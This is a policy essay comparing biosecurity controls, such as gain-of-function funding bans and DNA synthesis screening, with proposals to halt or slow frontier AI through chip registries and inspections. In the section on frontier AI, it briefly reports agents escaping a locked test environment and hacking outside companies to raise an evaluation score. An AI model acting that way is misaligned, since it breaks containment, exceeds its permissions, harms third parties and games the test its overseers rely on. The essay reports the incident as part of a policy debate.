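Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up universal surveillance after a specific danger appears. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to commit mass murder. The authorities could then have days or even hours to respond, but a system like the freedom tag would take many years to build. Nielsen, by contrast, treats universal surveillance as an extreme measure best considered when the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent.

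Bostrom also doubts that a visible danger would make governments act quickly. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. He therefore raises the possibility of building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

An unused surveillance system would still be dangerous. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and the first government that wanted to abuse them could do so. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The NSA's secret collection of telephone records after the September 2001 attacks gives this argument some support.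 But a system built in calm times would still be there in a panic, and if one had existed in 2001, officials would have had far more surveillance powers available to them.

The argument for haste is also strongest for dangers that give no warning, which a detector is least equipped to recognise. If experts can see a danger coming, they can design a detector to look for it, but there may also be time to control the ingredients or develop a defence.

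### Differential technological development

Even if people will eventually invent every dangerous technology, they may be able to influence the order. Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom advises scientists not to work on biological weapons and to think twice before improving machines that make DNA. He wants them to work instead on spotting disease outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programmes. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, except that it can be useful even if it only delays a dangerous technology.

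For example, a new weapon might create a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the defence arrives two years after the weapon, the total risk is about 21 per cent. If researchers delay the weapon by a year while work on the defence continues, the total risk falls to about 11 per cent. A scientist who says that somebody else would make the discovery anyway therefore overlooks that even a short delay may matter.

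Choosing which technologies to delay requires some idea of which are dangerous, but in Bostrom's urn metaphor nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give a clue to their colour. Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on foresight too easily. A mechanic has a mental map of what each part of a car does and which parts tend to fail, and Ćirković wants researchers to make a similar map of possible technologies, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He admits that such a map would be extremely complex. An accurate one would also be very dangerous, because it would show people who wanted to do harm which weapons they could develop. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself create them.

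Nielsen doubts that people will ever empty the urn, since there are far more possible technologies than anyone could explore. According to a summary by the Substack writer lydianottingham, his essay *Which Future?* concludes that the world's vulnerability depends on the ideas and institutions that guide the search. This challenges Bostrom's claim that continued research will eventually reach any black ball in the urn. The argument is less reassuring about a danger close to useful medicine, where thousands of people are already searching.

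Money is another obstacle. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen explains that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit of a safety measure goes to people who never paid for it. He suggests taxing technologies that harm bystanders, possibly including a danger tax on AI. He describes supplying enough safety alongside progress as a recurring problem that also affects genetic engineering and climate technology. A tax would be easier to set for harms that have already occurred than for a catastrophe that may never happen.

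Defences may also never arrive. Bostrom accepts that changing the order of inventions does not help if attack keeps a permanent advantage. Sotos adds that inventing a defence is only the start. Unless people can be vaccinated in advance, health services have to detect an attack, identify the germ, and then develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. An attacker can also switch to another germ. Influenza A's genome has about 14,000 letters, and changing just two of them gives some 880 million possible variants, though few would behave like a new virus. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is also pessimistic about defences, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

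Like surveillance, differential development can be worthwhile without meeting that standard. Clean indoor air and good masks would give some protection against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. By the table's arithmetic, a defence that cut the deaths from each attack by 90% would do as much good as a detector that stopped 90% of plotters, without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

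## Pathogen research and DNA synthesis: controls on laboratories and suppliers

Bostrom supported some measures short of universal surveillance, including letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Governments have begun to regulate DNA suppliers, and the United States also attaches conditions to funding for research on dangerous germs. American officials turned to funding after trying and failing to control what scientific journals published.

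### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infects humans and rarely spreads between them, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. NIH helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

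That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Under its proposal, scientists with a good reason could receive those details privately, much as Kurzweil and Joy had proposed for the 1918 influenza genome. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, as biologists had done before Asilomar, but the pause lasted a year.

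The plan for private access proved impractical. No institution existed to decide which of the world's virologists needed the details, or to stop them from passing the details on. Export controls generally exempt published research, but they could have applied to a paper that circulated privately among foreigners. Fouchier also explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus was less alarming than press reports had suggested. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

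Journals were a poor place to control the research because the scientists had finished the experiments before any editor saw the results. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference. A funder can refuse an experiment before it starts.

### From a funding pause to a ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Accidents at federal laboratories revived that dispute in 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In October the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. About twenty projects stopped,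 and NIH later let roughly half of them resume.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposals for research that might enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the panel and had sent only a few by early 2023. The department did not name the reviewers, so outsiders could not tell whether dangerous proposals were rare or agencies were failing to refer them.

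The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for new rules. The government released these on 20 July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

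The policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban covers work on mirror organisms and another reconstruction of the 1918 virus. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it also covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

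A single review body for the whole government will examine any project that might produce one of these outcomes and advise whether it falls under the ban. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals might do so, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and their institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations, including failing to recognise such a result. This is verification in the sense used for treaties, because researchers agree to the checks when they take federal money.

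The main gap is private research. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Universities that take any federal money for the life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop such work everywhere. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

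### The arguments over risky research

Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike the wording of the new ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for restrictions for years, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy's purpose is to discourage all infectious disease research. The suspensions since 2025 lend some support to her complaint, because they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

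Earlier policies relied more on lists of particular germs, so scientists could see whether the rules applied to them. The new policy covers every germ, as the treaty on biological weapons does, but leaves scientists unsure what it forbids. A university that could lose five years of funding has good reason to avoid any work that might be forbidden, including useful work.

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it can show which changes in a wild virus should worry health officials, giving them time to prepare vaccines. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. Opponents reply that safer experiments can answer many of the same questions, and that a wild virus may evolve differently from the one in the laboratory. They also point out that an accident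 could kill people around the world who had no say in the research.

The two sides disagree enormously about how likely an accident is. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby combined past accident rates with possible death tolls from a flu pandemic, and estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in Rotterdam, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. That figure is hard to believe, because it holds only if people and equipment almost never fail in unexpected ways, and the accidents of 2014 happened at some of the most experienced laboratories in the country. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate is also doubtful, since it requires a virus that can spread around the world and is about as deadly as H5N1 has been in known human cases. But the risk could be far below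 their estimates and still outweigh a modest scientific benefit, so a funder can reasonably demand strong evidence that an experiment is useful and that no safer one could replace it.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Conditions on grants cannot restrain people who work without one, but those people would usually still need synthetic DNA, which companies build to order from sequences that customers submit online. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments. In 2002 scientists spent $300,000 building a poliovirus genome, and equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP.

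IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 points where governments might intervene against biological attacks, and found DNA suppliers the most promising. A DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas the purchase of a petri dish reveals almost nothing about its intended use. Long, accurate DNA is also hard to produce. About 200 companies sell it, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

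Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. They also check the customer, for instance by looking at their employer, their publications and sanctions lists. If the software flags an order, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This step requires the most judgement, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study in October 2025 found that screening software missed some sequences, and that the companies had updated it before the study appeared.

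### Voluntary screening

In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the customer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Many people who wanted to prevent a repeat still preferred voluntary standards to law. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations were slow to write and hard to change when technology moved quickly. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. In 2010 the US health department issued the world's first national guidance on such screening, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, and updated it in 2023.

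The consortium's members have most of the world's capacity to make genes, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true because a few large companies do much of the business. The share of ordinary orders that companies screen is a poor measure of safety, because someone with bad intentions will not choose a supplier the way an ordinary customer does. In 2025, IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

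Companies have little commercial reason to screen DNA orders. The public receives nearly all the benefit, and a rival that skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such rivals may win the order. Large suppliers therefore want the government to make screening compulsory. They would gain if competitors had to bear the costs they already bear, but that does not make their argument wrong. Free screening software limits the burden on small firms.

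IFP thinks the system could work well without covering every supplier. It aims for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and for 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If each screening company caught nine dangerous orders in ten, the system would stop 72 per cent of dangerous orders placed with suppliers at random (0.8 × 0.9). IFP compares this to hidden radio trackers in cars, which reduced theft in American cities although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. The comparison holds only if customers do not know which suppliers screen. It also overstates deterrence, because the few people who would start a plague may not share a car thief's fear of prison.

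### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on DNA screening, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must use screening systems tested by NIST, the government's standards institute, and keep records for at least eight years. The systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The rules come fully into force in October 2027.

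Earlier American rules let suppliers vouch for themselves, so independent testing is an improvement. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomes the change but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy also makes it easier for customers to learn which companies screen, because researchers have to know where they may buy. This reduces the uncertainty on which IFP's plan relies.

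Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. A supplier that serves both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but one with only private customers need not change its practices. Closing this gap requires legislation. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen all customers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and executives of companies that make DNA signed an open letter in June supporting a legal requirement.

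Britain has detailed guidance but no compulsory screening. Under the October 2024 guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains. Customers ordering some sequences should also prove that they are legally allowed to have them. The British government has since called compulsory screening a priority. In the European Union, the proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening as part of a package that otherwise mostly loosens regulation. *Closing the implementation gap* describes the aim as preventing misuse while keeping a single market, which would be difficult if each member state wrote its own rules. New Zealand's government has also introduced legislation on screening.

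National rules can have some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the largest group of suppliers is in China, where American grants matter less, so American and European laws would leave much of the market unaffected.

### Benchtop machines

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it. Under the November policy, new machines that federally funded researchers buy must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. This moves the point of control from the DNA supplier to the machine's manufacturer.

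The Clipper chip also put a control inside a device, and it failed partly because anyone could use free software instead. Synthesizing DNA requires a physical machine, and the makers of these machines are easier to regulate than people who write programs. But Gronvall points out that the policy does nothing about the many machines laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to.

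### What screening costs in money and privacy

Suppliers pay for screening and pass what they can of the cost on to customers, and often through them to the public bodies that fund research. Comparing sequences is cheap because computers do it and several of the programs are free. Checking customers takes much longer. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

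Even a small fixed cost matters more as DNA gets cheaper, a problem Gronvall described to KPBS (2019). A $14.04 check adds less than 5 per cent to a new customer's $300 order. If the same DNA falls to $30, that check adds 47 per cent, while an AI-assisted check adds about 4 per cent. Without cheaper checks, the advantage of skipping them would keep growing.

The benefits are harder to estimate. A British analysis put them at £3.50 for every £1 spent on compulsory screening, or a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The result depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which can't be calculated from past cases because nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

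The same absence of attacks means almost every order the software flags will come from an innocent customer. Most will answer a few questions and receive their DNA, but under the American policy a flagged order may also leave a record with the FBI. An order can reveal a company's unpublished drug or the direction of a scientist's research, and suppliers will keep this information for eight years or more. Customer checks are likely to be hardest on people without an established employer or publications, such as founders of new companies or scientists in poor countries.

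This is still far less intrusive than collecting a nation's telephone records, because most people will never buy synthetic DNA. That would change if DNA machines became ordinary household equipment.

### Screening an order without revealing it

Suppliers can keep customers' orders private from outside services by running the screening software on their own computers. But every supplier then needs a copy of the list of hazards, and a detailed list could itself be dangerous.

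SecureDNA, a free system that the biologist Kevin Esvelt helped to found, uses cryptography to keep both the order and the list secret. It turns each stretch of DNA into a number and then, as in RSA, works with remainders after division. In a toy version that divides by 23, suppose that a stretch of DNA becomes the number 4:

1. The customer's computer disguises the 4 by raising it to a random power, say 3. This gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the computer sends the 18 to the screening service.
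2. The service raises 18 to its own secret power, 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
3. The customer's computer removes its disguise by raising 3 to the fourth power. This gives 81, which leaves 12.

Raising the original 4 to the fifth power gives 1,024, which also leaves a remainder of 12. The customer's computer has therefore got the scrambled form of its sequence without showing the service the 4 or learning the secret power. It then looks for 12 in a database of hazards that the service has scrambled with the same power. If 12 is there, the system flags the order. The real system uses enormous numbers and divides the secret power among several servers, so no single operator can unscramble the list.

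An ordinary supplier gains only part of this protection, because it has to know the sequence to make it. The method is more valuable for benchtop machines, which could get permission for each job without sending the design outside the laboratory. The method does not hide who the customer is, and investigators still need to see a flagged sequence to judge whether it is dangerous. Officials could also add harmless sequences to a secret list to learn who was working on them, so somebody independent would have to inspect the list.

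### How long the chokepoint will last

IFP presents screening as a way to buy time for vaccines, treatments and protective equipment, which could take years to reach everyone even if AI speeds up their development. It argues that nobody can yet replicate commercial production of gene-length DNA at home. The falling price of DNA and the spread of benchtop machines suggest that this barrier will weaken. Gronvall adds that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so screening would not cover every danger even if every supplier took part. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

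The controls on new machines could make the chokepoint last longer if they take effect before the machines are common. Manufacturers can build in a lock much more cheaply than governments can find and replace thousands of unlocked machines later. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none of them works full-time on benchtop machines.

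## Proposals to halt or slow frontier AI

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier AI model. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, so they could be a chokepoint for anyone who wants to halt or slow AI, as DNA suppliers are for engineered germs. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power behind the leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

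Interest in halting or slowing frontier AI grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

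### What supporters of a halt would give up

In October 2025, researchers and public figures issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would be a moratorium, lasting until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and until the public strongly supported it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. The signatories proposed giving up only systems that nobody has built yet.

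Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

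Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure many experts find plausible, is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power. The argument is strong if the estimate is roughly right, but the estimate comes from expert opinion and nobody can check it against past cases.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a shorter halt. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while they put safeguards in place. Semafor's *View* describes the plan and considers it politically far-fetched, but suggests that existing models could support years of economic growth in the meantime.

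In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that companies could lose their charters, and that the bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Read broadly, that might include models already on sale. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight and could veto it.

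Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Citing the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, they want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. A victory would require no new law or treaty, but it would not bind developers in China. It would also give executives a reason to stop talking about risks in public.

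### What a slower pace would give up

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing such work. The full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not call for anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many people signed it and why OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without changing their plans.

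In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of IFP also favour preparing the option to slow AI development. They warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits, so they want the government to begin with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some slowing now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his September plan, under which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation based on five principles:

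- Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

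The waiting period is a form of fine-grained relinquishment, because a company would give up one use of a model for a fixed time but could still sell it for other purposes. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to soon.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, wants the technology's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Critics say his plan leaves too much to judgement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would continue much as before, but with official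 approval. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which inspectors could check more easily than a claim that a model is safe.

OpenAI answered Amodei on the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The proposal has a similar weakness. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure even today's frontier, and a regulator would find it even harder to measure how far a machine had surpassed the people testing it.

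### Regulatory capture and resilience

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies influence the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic could afford testers and risk assessments that a new company might struggle to pay for. Its lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. In a public post reproduced by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complained that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. According to the article, that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe.

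That bill is a reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, but it does not show that safety rules are unnecessary. Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals and doubts only that the company will fight for them. Lawmakers could also reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the rules only to the most expensive training runs, which small companies cannot afford.

Participants in ChinaTalk's discussion of an earlier reply by Sacks considered whether ordinary product liability might be enough. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could pay for, but no developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere, a flaw David Forrest noticed in the case of nanotechnology. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

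Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on this than on the technology. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

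Resilience has clear advantages over a halt. Better computer security and stronger public institutions would be useful even if the worst predictions proved false, and neither requires a government to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may cost much less than any defence, and that attackers may have better tools for a time even where defence eventually wins. They also expect superintelligence to create new kinds of weapon. The two sides disagree mainly about speed. If organisations can adapt while AI improves, resilience may be enough for many dangers, but it would be a poor answer to a system that became uncontrollable within months. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is compatible with a government also preparing the tools the employees requested.

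### Counting chips and registering data centres

Verifying a halt would begin at the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave a few plants and track them to their buyers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide chip registry, customer checks like those DNA suppliers use, and later confirmation of each chip's location.

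Chips already in use would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory declarations with police work, intelligence gathering, tips from employees and surprise inspections. Investigators would also look for buildings that consume unusual amounts of electricity. The registry would reveal how much computing power lawful owners had and where they kept it, from which a rival could learn a good deal about a company's plans. Checking electricity records would also put factories and farms unrelated to AI under scrutiny.

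The MIRI treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, in a registered and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities, hospitals and small companies, but not households. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and their records would also show which customers were using the chips and when.

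Registration works only for data centres that their owners declare or somebody else finds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments cannot count on detecting rogue data centres and should track the chips themselves. This is sensible because a data centre looks much like any other warehouse, whereas a missing shipment of chips leaves a gap in the records.

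### Inspecting training runs

Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still have to determine how they were being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need regular physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might report the type of work automatically.

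Al Ramiah and colleagues describe stricter hardware controls, some of which they acknowledge are not ready for use. One would stop a chip after a set number of operations, and another would require its owner to obtain a new licence to keep it running. A third would let chips communicate only with a fixed set of other chips, so nobody could secretly join them into a larger cluster.

The treaty sorts training runs by size. The last column of the table assumes that each of 16 H100s performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its maximum speed for the fastest common type of AI arithmetic.

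| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |

A group that stayed under the 16-chip limit could carry out an unapproved medium-sized run without entering a monitored data centre, but would need two years of uninterrupted computing to exceed the treaty's main limit. The low chip limit matters because other proposals, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, would begin closer scrutiny only for clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster a tenth of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's limit, in under twelve days.

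Inspections could reveal far more about lawful users than a chip registry would. A developer's training methods and weights are among its most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. A hospital that uses a monitored data centre to analyse scans would want to be sure that inspectors could not see its patients' records. Drug companies raised a similar objection to inspection under the Biological Weapons Convention. A device that reported only whether a chip was training a model would protect these secrets much better than an inspector with access to the machine, provided each country trusted the device.

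### Limiting research

Limits on chips would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. MIRI's treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

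Authorities would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues want these measures to be unintrusive, and they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But this part of the treaty comes closest to surveillance. A company that buys thousands of chips can expect to answer questions about them, but intelligence agencies would watch some people merely because they had learned a skill. A lawful researcher might have to disclose unpublished ideas, contacts and plans for a new job. Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge would have required similar scrutiny of many more people.

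### How many people the authorities would watch

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. The number of organisations with more than 16 advanced chips is harder to estimate, but each must have spent roughly half a million dollars on them.

A ban on personal use would have to cover the more than one billion people who use AI, as well as anyone who could run a downloaded model offline. If the treaty instead covered 50,000 researchers, the authorities would monitor one researcher for every 20,000 users. This difference in scale is the strongest argument for acting at the training stage. A halt would still deprive everyone else of whatever the next models could have done for them, but it would not require anyone to read their conversations. Checks on individual users have a different purpose, which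 is to catch people who misuse existing models.

Enforcing a halt would require monitoring only a small number of targets as long as AI remains expensive to develop. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, the authorities would have to monitor households or give up enforcing the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that the authorities could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

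### Cheaper training, open-weight models and dispersed computing

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. To keep the same protection, the authorities would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three years.

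The thresholds for training would weaken just as quickly. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone gave about two years' worth of improvement. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the thresholds when tests show that developers can reach the same performance with less computing. This would keep the rules up to date but steadily extend them to smaller users. Research limits are essential to MIRI's plan because they are meant to avoid that.

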